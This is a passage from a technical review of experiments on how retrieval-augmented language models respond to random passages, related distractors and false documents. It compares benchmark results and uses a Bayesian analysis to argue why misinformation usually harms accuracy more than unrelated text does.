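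They attribute the benefit to these failures becoming rarer as more random passages were added. This explanation fits Llama3's placeholders well, but it doesn't fit every row. With the template and the 15-token limit, cut-off replies rose from 53.6% to 68.8% of Llama2's errors when the random passages were added, which works out to a slightly larger share of all its replies, so Llama2's gain in that row must have another cause.

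The original experiment stored each model's parameters at low precision to save memory. Mazuryk and colleagues conclude that this compression did not cause the effect, but that is also less settled than they suggest. At higher precision, MPT still gained about 10 points from random passages, but Llama2 did not gain. In one set of runs it fell from 60.89% to 53.58% with 14 random passages, and in another, shown in the first row of the table, it stayed level. Higher precision was enough to remove the benefit for Llama2 under the original prompt, although the benefit returned when they added the chat template.

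With the improved prompt and the 100-token limit, adding 14 random passages lowered all five models' scores by 0.2 to 2.6 points.

Qwen2.5 was an exception under a second new prompt, which asked for a short answer, or "Unsure about answer" if the model was not sure. Its score rose from 76.13% with the correct passage alone to 78.35% with 14 random passages added, while the other four models did slightly or moderately worse. Because this prompt also let the model avoid answering, the random passages may have changed how often Qwen2.5 did so. Under the other new prompt, Qwen2.5 scored 87.06% with no random passages, so choosing a better prompt helped far more than adding noise.

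Mazuryk and colleagues tested only random passages in the improved set-up. They had compared these with related distractors only in the original set-up, where Llama2 scored 41.41% with 14 distractors, about 17 points lower than with 14 random passages. Cut-off replies and needless refusals might also explain some of that gap. It probably would not vanish entirely in the improved set-up, since related distractors also hurt the much newer models in NoisyBench more than random text did, but nobody has measured how much of the 2024 gap would remain.

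### Bible passages in a kidney medicine exam

Wu, Koo and colleagues (2024) make a similar claim in *Adversarial Databases Improve Success in Retrieval-based Large Language Models*. They gave five open models 858 multiple-choice questions on nephrology, the study of the kidneys. Their "adversarial" databases were an English Bible and a collection of random words, which this report counts as unrelated text rather than text written to mislead.

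For each question, a keyword search picked the three closest chunks, each about 1,000 words long, from one database. The two relevant databases were the study guide that goes with the questions and UpToDate, a clinical reference work. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Model | No documents | Study guide | UpToDate | Bible | Random words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | 40.2 | 59.2 | 54.3 | 54.6 | 55.3 |
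| Gemma 7B | 36.8 | 41.1 | 37.2 | 38.1 | 38.1 |
| Zephyr 7B | 29.3 | 33.4 | 32.9 | 32.3 | 21.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | 53.7 | 57.0 | 55.4 | 51.7 | 40.4 |
| Phi-3 | 51.4 | 51.0 | 48.4 | 48.2 | 42.4 |

Mixtral gained about as much from the Bible and from random words as from a medical reference work. Gemma gained about one point from each of the three. But random words lowered Llama 3's score by more than 13 points, Phi-3's by 9 and Zephyr's by 8.

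The criticism of *The Power of Noise* could also apply to Mixtral's result. This is an inference, because Mazuryk and colleagues did not examine the nephrology test. A script searched each reply for patterns that showed which option the model had chosen. Without documents, Mixtral may often have phrased its answers in ways the script missed. If its phrasing became more regular when the prompt contained a block of context, almost any added text would have raised its score. That would fit the nearly identical results with UpToDate, the Bible and random words. Counting the replies from which the script could not extract an option, with and without documents, would test this.

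Wu and colleagues instead propose that extra text shifts the model's attention to more useful parts of the question. They illustrate this with attention maps from DistilBERT, a much smaller model that they did not test on the exam. The maps show that added text changes attention, but not that this change improved Mixtral's answers.

None of the databases contained deliberately false medical information, and the questions weren't guaranteed to come with a correct document. The results therefore aren't evidence that misinformation helps a model, despite the paper's title.

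### A false passage beside a correct one

In *Pandora's Box or Aladdin's Lamp*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) included false passages in their comparison. Their benchmark, NoiserBench (separate from NoisyBench), covers seven kinds of noise, including misspellings, stray web links and questions with false premises. To make the false passages, which they call counterfactual noise, they had ChatGPT write evidence for a wrong answer, then used another model to check that the passage supported it.

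To make scoring easier, they made each question multiple-choice with four options: the right answer, two wrong ones and "Uncertain". They put the correct document in the middle of the list of documents. The table gives average accuracy over seven datasets, in percent.

| Documents in the input | Llama3-8B | Qwen2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.58 | 43.01 |
| Correct document alone | 86.57 | 86.46 |
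| Correct, with false documents | 45.58 | 33.96 |
| Correct, with related distractors | 85.37 | 83.65 |
| Correct, with off-topic documents | 88.73 | 86.60 |
| Correct, with strings of random words | 89.89 | 88.11 |

Adding false documents to a correct one lowered Llama3's average score by 41 points and Qwen2's by more than 52, whereas adding off-topic documents lowered neither. On average, both models did worse with the mix of correct and false documents than with no documents. One of the exceptions was Llama3 on Bamboogle, a set of questions that take several steps to answer, where it scored 61.6% with the mixed documents and 32.0% with none.

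The multiple-choice format probably exaggerates the difference between false documents and related distractors. A passage written to support a wrong answer supports one of the listed options. A related distractor might mention a misleading name or date that is not among the options, so the model is less likely to answer with it. This may be why related distractors lowered these models' scores by only 1 to 3 points, when a single one lowered Llama2's by almost 14 in the free-text test. The format is less likely to explain the whole gap between false and off-topic documents, which exceeds 40 points for both models.

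Wu and colleagues also conclude that some noise is beneficial, including strings of random words. On one dataset, adding such strings raised the average accuracy of eight models from 72.21% to 79.71%. Most of this gain came from Llama2-13B, which went from 29.33% to 72.33%, while the other seven models gained only 2.4 points on average. Llama2-13B's initial score suggests that it was failing at the format of the test, since the prompt contained the correct document and guessing among four options would score about 25%. This is again an inference, but the pattern looks much like the one with Llama3's placeholders.

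They also checked by hand whether the noise made the models' reasoning clearer, comparing 100 pairs of replies from each dataset. On average, the reply with noise was clearer in 37 pairs and the reply without it in 31, with no real difference in the rest. This is weak evidence that random text improves reasoning.

### Changing the mixture of ten documents

A real search may return several correct documents and several bad ones. *Magic Mushroom* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark of 11,393 questions that lets researchers choose the mixture. Most of its tests supply ten documents per question. It has four kinds of bad document, described below for questions that take a single step to answer.

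| Name in Magic Mushroom | How the researchers made it | Closest term used here |
|---|---|---|
| Distracting | They replaced the key fact in a correct document with a wrong one | False document |
| Low quality | They put false details into related passages that do not answer the question, or chose passages with little information or broken formatting | Related distractor, often with false details |
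| Inconsequential | They took accurate text from near the correct passage and checked that it lacked the answer | Related distractor |
| Irrelevant | They took a passage from a page about a different question | Unrelated document |

GPT-4 graded each answer for correctness, with partial credit, and the researchers converted the grades to a scale from 0 to 100. They recorded abstentions separately.

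When each kind of bad document was added separately, false documents did the most harm and unrelated ones the least. With every kind except false documents, scores did not fall steeply until about 90% of the documents were bad, so one correct document was often enough if the others did not contradict it. False documents also increased abstentions the most, so some of the lost points came from models declining to answer when the documents disagreed.

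Zhang and colleagues write that the correctness score of Llama-3.1-8B dropped to 40.56 when only 10% of the documents were false, which makes the harm look worse than it was. That score comes from a version of the system called SKR, in which the model first decides whether it needs documents. With ten correct documents, this version scored only 41.5, so one false document lowered the score by about a point.

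Tests with mixed documents give a better idea of the damage that bad documents do. Zhang and colleagues designed four mixtures of ten documents to resemble different search conditions. The table leaves out the low-quality and inconsequential documents that made up the rest of each mixture.

| Correct | False | Unrelated | Llama-3.1-8B score | Qwen2.5-7B score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 75.2 | 63.4 |
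| 3 | 3 | 2 | 46.8 | 36.6 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 69.9 | 55.4 |
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 47.5 | 33.6 |

The top two rows have the same number of correct documents. With three false documents instead of one, Llama-3.1-8B scored 28 points lower and Qwen2.5-7B 27 points lower, despite fewer unrelated documents. But scores were much lower with three correct and three false documents than with two of each, and Llama-3.1-8B did about as well with two correct and four false documents as with three of each. So the other documents in the mixture, or differences between individual passages, must also have mattered.

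Even in the worst of these mixtures, both models scored higher than with no documents, where Llama-3.1-8B scored 36.8 and Qwen2.5-7B scored 16.3. In NoiserBench, false documents pushed average scores below the no-document baseline. The models may have avoided this drop in Magic Mushroom because it does not give them a list of wrong answers to choose from, and because these mixtures contain two or three correct documents.

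Zhang and colleagues also measured how the documents changed the answers a model would have given without them. A model's score with documents should equal

score without documents + gains on questions it had got wrong − losses to worse answers − losses to new abstentions.

The next table shows the same analysis for random mixtures of all four kinds of bad document, about a third of which are false. The totals differ slightly from the sums because of rounding.

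| Model and number of bad documents out of ten | Without documents | Gains | Lost to worse answers | Lost to abstentions | With documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, 5 bad | 36.8 | 42.0 | 4.8 | 0.0 | 73.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 9 bad | 36.8 | 21.4 | 12.8 | 0.4 | 44.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 10 bad | 36.8 | 5.5 | 23.4 | 0.8 | 18.0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, 5 bad | 41.2 | 41.9 | 1.8 | 1.4 | 79.8 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, 9 bad | 41.2 | 21.5 | 4.4 | 5.9 | 52.2 |
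| Qwen2.5-72B, 10 bad | 41.2 | 4.7 | 13.5 | 18.0 | 14.2 |

With no correct document left, the two models scored similarly for different reasons. Llama-3.1-8B mostly gave worse answers to questions it had answered correctly before, while Qwen2.5-72B lost more of its points by declining to answer.

Filtering the documents did not reliably help. CRAG, a method that checks the retrieved documents before the model answers, raised Llama-3.1-8B's score from 46.8 to 54.8 when three documents were correct and three were false. When three were correct and only one was false, it lowered the score from 75.2 to 65.1, perhaps because it also removed useful text.

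### Results from an ordinary search engine

In all these tests, the researchers chose the bad documents. Cao, Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Retrieval Robustness of Large Language Models*, instead used whatever a Wikipedia search returned. They gave 11 models 1,500 questions, each with 5 to 100 search results, which did not always include a correct document. They excluded planted false facts, so the experiment mainly shows how models handle the related distractors that accompany useful results.

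The study measured robustness in three ways. The first, the "no-degradation rate", is the share of runs in which the model answers at least as well with documents as without them. The second is how often a longer list of retrieved documents gives an answer at least as good as every shorter list does. The third is how little the score changes when the same documents are reordered. All 11 models scored above 80% on all three measures, and GPT-4o and o3-mini scored above 90%.

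These figures are reassuring, but the no-degradation rate is easy to overrate. If each answer is simply right or wrong, then

no-degradation rate = 1 − share of questions answered correctly without documents and incorrectly with them.

A question that the model gets wrong both with and without search results counts as a success, so a model that is always wrong would score 100%. Larger models often scored lower than smaller ones because they knew more answers to begin with and so had more to lose. Mistral-Large did worse with search results on about 14% of the questions, and it also did worse overall. If a model knows 60% of the answers, losing 14 points means losing almost a quarter of its correct answers.

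For most models, accuracy generally rose as the list of results grew, although longer lists also spoiled some answers that had been right with fewer documents. In an ordinary search, each additional result may contain the answer, and this can outweigh the harm done by the distractors that come with it. Extra related distractors lowered accuracy in *The Power of Noise*, but in that experiment the correct passage was always there already.

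Cao and colleagues also tried asking models to pick out the relevant documents before answering, but this did not make them more robust. Robustness did improve when models first wrote an answer from memory and then saw that draft along with the search results. The draft helped models keep answers they already knew, but tended to limit how much they could gain from the documents.

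## Why false and unrelated documents affect a model differently

In most experiments so far, false documents lowered accuracy more than unrelated ones did. A short calculation with invented numbers shows why this is expected. It also shows how a false document could help a model, which is the best theoretical argument for the hypothesis.

### How far a document should shift a belief

Bayes' rule states how much a piece of evidence should change a belief. In its odds form,

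odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio,

where the likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if one answer is true, divided by its probability if the other is true. Language models don't explicitly calculate this, so the rule is a standard to compare them with and not a description of how they work.

Suppose a model assigns an 80% probability to the Kestrel Bridge having opened in 1932, the true year, and 20% to 1947. The odds are 4 to 1 in favor of 1932. The model then receives a false document that gives the year as 1947. If it treats the document as reliable, it should rate such a text as much more likely to exist, say ten times more, if the bridge opened in 1947 than if it opened in 1932. The odds on 1932 become 4 to 10, and its probability falls to 4/14, or about 29%. A passage about sourdough is equally likely to exist whichever year is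 right, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and the probability of 1932 stays at 80%.

A false document, unlike an unrelated one, can mislead even a reader who weighs evidence perfectly, if the reader has no reason to distrust it.

A false document can help a model that has identified it as false. Suppose a question has four possible years as answers, each with a probability of 25%. The false document rules out the year it gives, and the other three rise to about 33% each. An unrelated document doesn't rule out any of the years, so in this case the model copes better with misinformation than with irrelevant text.

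The benefit of ruling out a wrong answer shrinks quickly as the number of possible answers grows. Ruling out one of a hundred equally likely years raises the probability of each remaining year from 1% to about 1.01%. Elimination could help in a multiple-choice exam, but it would seldom help much with an open question.

The model must also recognize false documents often enough to make up for the ones it trusts. In the two-year example, recognizing the falsehood raises the probability of 1932 to 100%, while trusting it lowers the probability to 2/7. If the model recognizes a share d of false documents, the average probability it gives to the truth is

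d + (1 − d) × 2/7,

which exceeds the 80% it would have with an unrelated document only when d is above 72%. In the four-year example, a trusted false document lowers the probability of the true year to 1/13, or about 8%, and the break-even value of d is about 68%. These thresholds depend on the invented numbers, but in both examples a model that caught half of the false documents would have been better off with sourdough.

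False documents could also help because they may contain true and useful facts. A passage that wrongly dates the bridge's opening to 1947 might correctly name the governor who opened it. A model that has learned when that governor held office could use this to reject the date and infer the right year. This could help with open questions too, but the model still has to distinguish the true parts of the passage from the false ones.

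### Weighing a document against what the model knows

On this account, a confident model should be harder to mislead than an unsure one, and an outlandish claim should be less persuasive than a plausible one. *ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) found both effects in models that are now old. Wu, Wu and Zou wrote 1,294 questions about drug doses, sports records, news, dates, names and places, and altered the answer in each supporting document by different amounts. The figures below are percentages. The first three columns cover cases where the model's own answer was right and the document was wrong, and the last covers the reverse.

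| Model | Kept its right answer | Adopted the false answer | Gave another answer | Adopted the right answer from a correct document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 58.5 | 31.3 | 10.2 | 90.1 |
| Claude Sonnet | 43.6 | 40.1 | 16.3 | 88.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 | 38.8 | 49.0 | 12.2 | 86.0 |
| GPT-4o | 32.7 | 60.8 | 6.5 | 90.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | 23.7 | 62.6 | 13.7 | 84.1 |
| Llama-3 | 20.8 | 52.9 | 26.3 | 79.3 |

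All six models followed correct documents more often than false ones. Claude Opus and GPT-4o accepted correct documents equally often, but GPT-4o adopted almost twice as many false answers. A model can therefore resist some false documents and still benefit from correct ones.

Wu and colleagues measured a model's confidence as the probability it assigned to the words of its original answer. The more confident the model was, the less often it followed the document. Across the six subjects, a rise of 10 percentage points in confidence went with a fall of 1 to 4.5 points in this rate (trend-line slopes of −0.1 to −0.45).

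The trend lines slope in the right direction, but an ideal reader would respond much more sharply near certainty. With a likelihood ratio of 10, the probability of the false answer should fall from 71% to 9% as prior confidence in the truth rises from 80% to 99%. The steepest trend line falls by less than 9 points over that range. The comparison is rough, because word probabilities measure confidence imperfectly and a straight line can miss a steep drop at one end.

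Models also followed a document less often when its answer was further from their own. Some altered numbers were ten times too large or too small, and some altered names were jokes, such as "Miameme" for Miami. A small error, such as a plausible but wrong dose, is more dangerous because the model is more likely to follow it.

Newer work still finds that retrieved documents override what models learned in training. *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval* (2026) tested two models only on questions they could answer without documents, and misleading text still strongly influenced both models' answers.

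### Recognizing a falsehood without acting on it

The elimination argument requires a model to recognize false text and then use that knowledge. *How does Misinformation Affect Large Language Model Behaviors and Preferences?* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested these abilities separately. Its benchmark, MisBench, contains over ten million generated texts about 431,113 questions.

Peng and colleagues first showed models a single false passage and asked whether it was misinformation. When the passage contained a single-step factual error and the model had the relevant knowledge, GPT-4o flagged it 91.4% of the time, Llama3-70B 75.1% and Llama3-8B only 19.2%. When the models lacked that knowledge, the figures fell to 88.2%, 64.7% and 16.9%. These drops are surprisingly small, and Peng and colleagues conclude that models can detect falsehoods from inconsistencies in the text. Alternatively,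 some models may give the same answer for almost any passage. Every passage was false, so a model that always answered yes would score 100%. Random guessing would score 50%, so Llama3-8B's much lower scores suggest a strong bias towards answering no.

Models then answered questions that they could answer correctly on their own, but with a false passage in the prompt. Every model tested this way had a "memorization ratio" below 20%, meaning that it relied on the passage far more than on its own correct knowledge. Evidently, a model that can flag a false passage on request may still use one. In an earlier experiment, DeepSeek-R1 adopted 78% of false answers, sometimes right after explaining the error.

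Models did better when Peng and colleagues supplied two conflicting texts. They conclude that models are better at comparing texts than at judging one alone. But one of the two texts was correct, which alone could explain the improvement. In the two-year example, a trusted correct document multiplies the odds on 1932 by 10, which cancels the effect of the false document and restores the odds to 4 to 1. Testing models on one false text paired with one unrelated text would show whether comparison itself helps.

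Telling a model to look for errors is a more direct way to make it use its knowledge. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Unraveling Misinformation Propagation in LLM Reasoning*, added false equations to the prompts for 400 math problems. They scored each model only on problems it had solved once without the false equations. Replies vary from run to run, so the baseline is below 100%.

| Model | No false equations | False equations | False equations, told to correct errors |
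|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 98.0 | 85.6 | 88.2 |
| Llama-3.2-90B | 96.4 | 56.7 | 69.1 |
| Qwen-2-72B | 95.2 | 73.5 | 74.9 |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 88.4 | 38.3 | 44.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 88.3 | 38.4 | 38.7 |
| Mixtral 8×22B | 88.2 | 55.8 | 55.0 |
| Mixtral 8×7B | 76.9 | 26.4 | 21.4 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 71.7 | 40.7 | 26.8 |

The instruction helped five of the eight models, but none recovered its baseline accuracy. The smallest Llama model lost another 14 points, largely because its corrections were wrong.

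Feng and colleagues also examined the written reasoning. With the instruction, models corrected the errors accurately in 48.25% of cases, made faulty or incomplete corrections in 34.75%, and attempted none in 17.00%. In a separate check, they followed the false equations 31.00% of the time. Without the instruction, they corrected the errors accurately in only 9.75% of cases and followed them in 41.75%. The 48% correction rate is well below the break-even values in the invented examples, although those values don't apply directly to math.

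Corrections also helped more when they came early, presumably because the error had not yet affected other steps. When Feng and colleagues wrote an accurate correction into the first step of the reasoning, Llama-3.2-11B's accuracy rose from 38% to about 77%. That is still below the model's baseline of 88%, so recognizing the falsehood reduced the damage but did not make the falsehood useful. These problems were unlikely to reveal a benefit, since the models could already solve them and ruling out one wrong equation leaves endless others.

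Training worked better than instructions. After training on examples with an accurate correction in the first step, GPT-4o-mini reached 95.7% with the false equations in its prompt, provided it also received the instruction. Its weakness seems to have been partly a tendency to accept what the prompt contains, not only a lack of knowledge.

### What makes a false claim persuasive

Models should give a trusted source more weight than a doubtful one, and they do distinguish between sources, though not always sensibly. *MedMisBench* (Zhou, Zou and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven model configurations, including versions of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 10,932 medical questions. Adding one false sentence supporting a wrong option lowered average accuracy from 71.1% to 38.0%. It overturned 51.5% of previously correct answers, and in most of those cases the model switched to the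 option the sentence supported.

The source of the claim made a large difference. Claims presented as a patient's belief overturned 18.5% of right answers, while claims attributed to a guideline or another clinical document overturned 69.5%. Plain statements with no source overturned 65.2%. A model can reasonably give a patient's guess less weight than a guideline, but treating an unsourced sentence almost like a guideline is much harder to justify, and retrieved passages often consist of unsourced sentences.

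The content of the claim mattered too. Invented exceptions to a medical rule overturned 64.1% of right answers, and false numerical thresholds overturned 60.9%. Claims that tied the wrong option to a striking but irrelevant detail overturned only 20.9%. This is one of the few comparisons within a single benchmark between outright false rules and something close to a related distractor. However, the questions differed between types of claim, which may explain part of the gap.

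Some of the overturned answers may not have been errors, because the added sentence could have made the official answer wrong. A panel of clinicians, clinical students and researchers reviewed a sample of 89 items and judged that in 84.3% of them the official answer remained correct after the sentence was added.

Zhou and colleagues also showed models a sentence supporting each answer option, including a true one for the right answer. Accuracy was then 70.5%, almost the same as with no added text, despite the larger number of false claims. On one set of expert-level questions, it rose from 48.7% to 56.3%. The added true sentence is a simpler explanation for this rise than a benefit from misinformation. Models still got wrong about a quarter of the questions in that set that they had originally answered correctly.

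More reasoning had mixed effects. With one false sentence added, GPT-5.4 lost 39.6% of its right answers without reasoning and 36.1% with medium reasoning. For the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, going from minimal to medium reasoning raised the loss from 37.5% to 54.0%. Warning models that the added context might be false reduced the loss by 10 to 14 points in the three configurations tested. Unlike a general warning, web search gives a model an independent reason to doubt the claim. It helped Gemini 3.1 Pro more, cutting its loss on a set of especially hard questions from 81.5% to 16.1%.

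Longer supporting evidence can persuade a model even when a bare claim does not. In *The Facade of Truth*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked models to rate their belief in false news claims from 1 (strongly disbelieve) to 5 (strongly believe). The table gives average ratings for the subtlest claims. "Weak evidence" is a first draft of fabricated support, and "strong evidence" is a version revised to be hard to refute. In the last column, models saw a warning about the evidence's deceptive intent before the evidence itself.

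| Model | Claim alone | Weak evidence | Strong evidence | Strong evidence with warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.94 | 1.72 | 3.91 | 2.81 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 2.39 | 2.27 | 4.07 | 3.00 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 2.56 | 2.68 | 3.85 | 2.99 |
| Qwen-turbo, with reasoning | 2.03 | 2.15 | 4.05 | 2.71 |

Weak evidence made GPT-5 and GPT-3.5-turbo slightly more skeptical. Under Bayes' rule, belief in a claim should fall when the best available support for it is poor, so here false text moved the models slightly toward the truth. Strong evidence had a much larger effect in the other direction. Wan and colleagues report that it raised belief by an average of 93.0% across all the models, from roughly 2 to 4 on this scale. Turning off Qwen-turbo's reasoning lowered its rating with strong evidence from 4.05 to 3.36, so reasoning made it easier to persuade.

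This is only partly a failure of reasoning. The claims distorted news stories that a model might not know, and a careful human reader with no other source might also have believed them. But the warned models still believed the claims more than when they saw no evidence, which is more worrying because, in the Bayesian account, evidence that the reader knows to be fabricated shouldn't raise belief. The warnings may also have been unusually good, because GPT-4.1 wrote both the warnings and the evidence. When Qwen2.5-72B wrote the warnings, GPT-5's rating fell only to 3.51.

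### How a passage without the answer can distract

Related distractors need not support any answer, so in the idealized account they should do little harm. Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *The Distracting Effect*, measured how far real models depart from this. They gave a model a question q and a passage p that did not contain the answer, and told it to reply "NO-RESPONSE" if the passage lacked one. The distracting effect is the probability that it replies with something else:

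DE(q, p) = 1 − P(NO-RESPONSE | q, p).

A score near 0 means the model identifies the passage as useless, and a score near 1 means it nearly always answers anyway. The measure doesn't check whether the answer is correct, so a model that ignores the passage and answers correctly from memory also gets a high score. For this reason, Amiraz and colleagues use the measure mainly to compare passages for the same question.

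Passages with higher distraction scores reduced accuracy more. With only a correct passage in the prompt, the seven models answered between 78.5% and 84.1% of the Natural Questions queries correctly. The next table shows how many percentage points each model lost when the prompt also contained a weakly distracting passage (score below 0.2) or a strongly distracting one (above 0.8).

| Model | Lost with a weak distractor | Lost with a strong distractor |
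|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 1.0 | 5.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.5 | 6.7 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 2.0 | 8.7 |
| Falcon-3-7B | 2.6 | 10.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3.2 | 11.1 |
| Falcon-3-3B | 4.4 | 11.4 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 5.4 | 11.5 |

Strong distractors lowered every model's score by 6 to 12 points, with the 70-billion-parameter model losing the least. The same passages tended to distract different models. The useless passages that a search engine ranked highest were the most distracting, and adding a reranker to improve the search made the top few even more distracting.

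Amiraz and colleagues also generated passages that mention a wrong answer only to deny it. These passages had a higher average distracting effect on Llama-3.1-8B than passages that merely discussed a related topic, although an ideal reader would use them to rule out the wrong answer. In one example, the question is which film features the song "On the Road Again", and the passage describes *Smokey and the Bandit II* as a popular but mistaken answer. Falcon-3-3B still gave that answer, apparently because the passage mentioned it, even though the prompt also contained a passage with the right film.

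That failure may be less common in larger models. One passage had a distracting effect of 1.00 on Falcon-3-3B but only 0.04 on Llama-3.3-70B. Training can also reduce distraction. After Llama-3.1-8B was trained on highly distracting passages, its accuracy on Natural Questions prompts with no relevant passage rose from 12.8% to 32.0%, compared with 21.0% after training on ordinary search results.

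### Signs of distraction inside the model

In Lee and colleagues' NoisyBench tests, scores fell more with related distractors than with random documents. They also measured how similar each question and its added text were, and sorted the pairs into five groups. As similarity rose, accuracy fell and the model's reasoning grew longer. Longer distractors did not produce longer replies, so the extra reasoning was probably a response to the distractors' content rather than their length.

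A plausible explanation is that a model can rule out the sourdough passage at once but has to process a passage about the bridge further before finding that it lacks the opening year. But the groups differed in more than similarity. The most similar texts would mostly have been distractors written to resemble the question and suggest typical mistakes, while random documents would mostly have fallen into the least similar groups. The results therefore can't separate the effect of similarity from that of the suggested mistakes.

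In the earlier experiment, DeepSeek-R1 gave much shorter replies with false passages than with irrelevant ones, so long reasoning is also not a general sign of misinformation. The model can stop once a false document supplies an answer, but it may keep looking for one when the document is irrelevant.

In another test, Lee and colleagues added up to ten related distractors and measured the entropy of the model's output. Entropy is here a measure of uncertainty, calculated for each token as

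H = −Σ p log p,

where p is the probability of each possible continuation. It is low when one continuation is almost certain and high when many are about equally likely. Entropy rose as the number of distractors grew, which fits a model that becomes less sure of its answer. This test did not include outright false documents. A persuasive one could have the opposite effect and make the model certain of a wrong answer, so low entropy would not show that an answer is safe.

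The last analysis concerned attention. In simplified form, each attention unit gives every token i a score s and a weight

a(i) = exp(s(i)) / Σ exp(s(j)),

and its output is the sum of a(i) × v(i), where v(i) is the information carried by token i. The weights always add up to 1. Using simple arithmetic problems with irrelevant numbers added, Lee and colleagues found that Qwen3-4B-Thinking gave the distractors far more attention when it answered wrongly than when it answered correctly.

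This doesn't prove that attention to the distractors caused the errors. A hard problem might make the model both attend more to the extra numbers and get the answer wrong. The model might also attend to a distractor to reject it, as Lee and colleagues acknowledge. And a large attention weight has little effect if the information it multiplies is small or if later parts of the model cancel it out. A causal test would block attention to the distractors, leave everything else unchanged, and count how many wrong answers become right. For comparison, it would also need to block attention to an equal amount of other text, in case blocking attention to any text changes the answers.

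### Why unrelated text still does harm

All seven models in NoisyBench had lower average scores with unrelated text, though an ideal reader would lose nothing from it. Part of the reason may be that attention weights must add up to 1. If one useful token has an attention score of 5 and each of n irrelevant tokens has a score of 0, the useful token gets a weight of exp(5)/(exp(5) + n). That is about 60% with 100 irrelevant tokens and 1.5% with 10,000. These attention scores are invented, and trained models can separate useful from useless text much more sharply, so the example shows how irrelevant text could dilute attention but not how much this matters.

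Unrelated text can also make a model abstain. In *IRB* (2026), models often recognized that the retrieved text was irrelevant and declined to answer, but models that already knew the right answer tended to keep it when the search returned incorrect results. This seems to contradict *ClashEval*, but "incorrect" in *IRB* probably refers to failed searches rather than documents that assert a wrong answer. If so, a useless document leaves what the model knows mostly intact, which is roughly consistent with Bayes' rule.

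Another explanation is that models treat any text they are given as relevant. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentNoiseBench*, tested about two dozen models on tasks that required using tools, talking to simulated users or searching for facts. Noise lowered accuracy by 20.8% on average. The researchers examined the models' reasoning and report that reasoning models often mistook noise for an important signal and produced elaborate arguments to explain it, which led to solutions that looked rigorous but were wrong.

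For the bridge question, a model might treat the sourdough passage as a clue, perhaps inferring that a bakery opened near the bridge in the same year. In Bayesian terms, it would give the passage a likelihood ratio other than 1. A model that is better at finding connections could more easily infer one that doesn't exist. Wang and colleagues attribute this behavior to training data from which developers have removed most noise. Their explanation is plausible, but they did not test it by training a model on noisier data.

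The paper's scores do not strongly support its claim that reasoning models are generally less robust. The table below averages the individual models' relative losses when the tools returned noisy results.

| Task | Models without reasoning | Models with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Search for facts | 18% | 22% |
| Tool use, τ²-Bench | 38% | 31% |
| Tool use, VitaBench | 26% | 21% |

Reasoning models lost more on search, the task closest to answering questions from retrieved documents, but less on both tool-use benchmarks. The two groups also contain different models, so even the difference on search may not come from reasoning.

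In this benchmark, "noise" includes failed tools, incomplete replies, factual errors, misleading content and redundant text. Wang and colleagues designed it to be as disruptive as possible while leaving each task solvable. Tool failures did the most damage. Redundant text, the closest match to unrelated documents, was among the milder kinds. Entropy also stayed high from the middle of a task onward when tool results were noisy, but Wang and colleagues describe this as only a correlation.

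### An experiment that would test the elimination argument

None of these experiments compares a false document labeled as false, the same document without the label, and an unrelated document. That comparison would test whether models can use a false document once they know it is false. The table gives the probability that an ideal reader would assign to the right answer in the two invented examples.

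| Document in the prompt | Two candidate years, 4 to 1 odds | Four equally likely years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 25% |
| Unrelated | 80% | 25% |
| False, without a label | 29% | 8% |
| False, labeled as false | 100% | 33% |

Researchers should use documents of equal length, test every question in all four conditions, and count right answers, wrong answers and abstentions separately. They should label some unrelated documents too, because any warning might make a model more careful or more likely to abstain. They should also attach the "false" label to some correct documents to test whether the model evaluates the claim or only follows the label.

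The warnings in *The Facade of Truth* come closest to this design. They reduced the effect of the false evidence without eliminating it, which suggests that labeled false documents might still do more harm than unrelated ones. But the warnings described an intent to deceive instead of stating that the claim was false, the models rated claims instead of answering questions, and the experiment included no unrelated text for comparison.

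If false documents labeled as false did help a model, the type of question would indicate why. A gain only on multiple-choice questions would suggest that the model had used the documents to rule out wrong answers, which helps little on open questions because hundreds of other answers remain. A gain on open questions would suggest that the model had used true facts elsewhere in the document. In that case, removing those facts while keeping the false claim should make the gain disappear.

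## Tests with real misleading text, search agents and public chatbots

Most of the false documents described so far came from language models told to support a wrong answer, or from scripts that swapped one fact for another. They state a single wrong answer clearly, which may make it unusually easy for a model to adopt. Text that people write for each other more often misleads by leaving something out, treating an opinion as a fact, or giving a true figure for the wrong year. Unlike the laboratory set-ups, agents and chatbots that run their own searches can look for a second source when something seems wrong.

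Misleading text still made most of the systems tested under these conditions perform much worse. But few of the tests included unrelated text, so they are better evidence of how much harm misinformation does than of whether irrelevant text would do less.

### Political claims and Reddit posts

*Worse than Zero-shot?* (Zeng, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) introduces RAGuard, a benchmark built from 2,648 claims by US presidential candidates. The fact-checking organization PolitiFact had already rated the claims, and about half were true. For each claim, the researchers ran a Google search limited to Reddit and collected the top ten posts. The final collection has 16,331 documents, averaging 161 words each.

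GPT-4 then classified each document as supporting its claim, contradicting it or doing neither. Documents counted as "supporting" if this classification agreed with PolitiFact's verdict (16.4% of the collection) and as "misleading" if it disagreed (11.1%). The remaining 72.5% counted as "unrelated", although they are on the same topic as the claim and would be related distractors in this report's terms.

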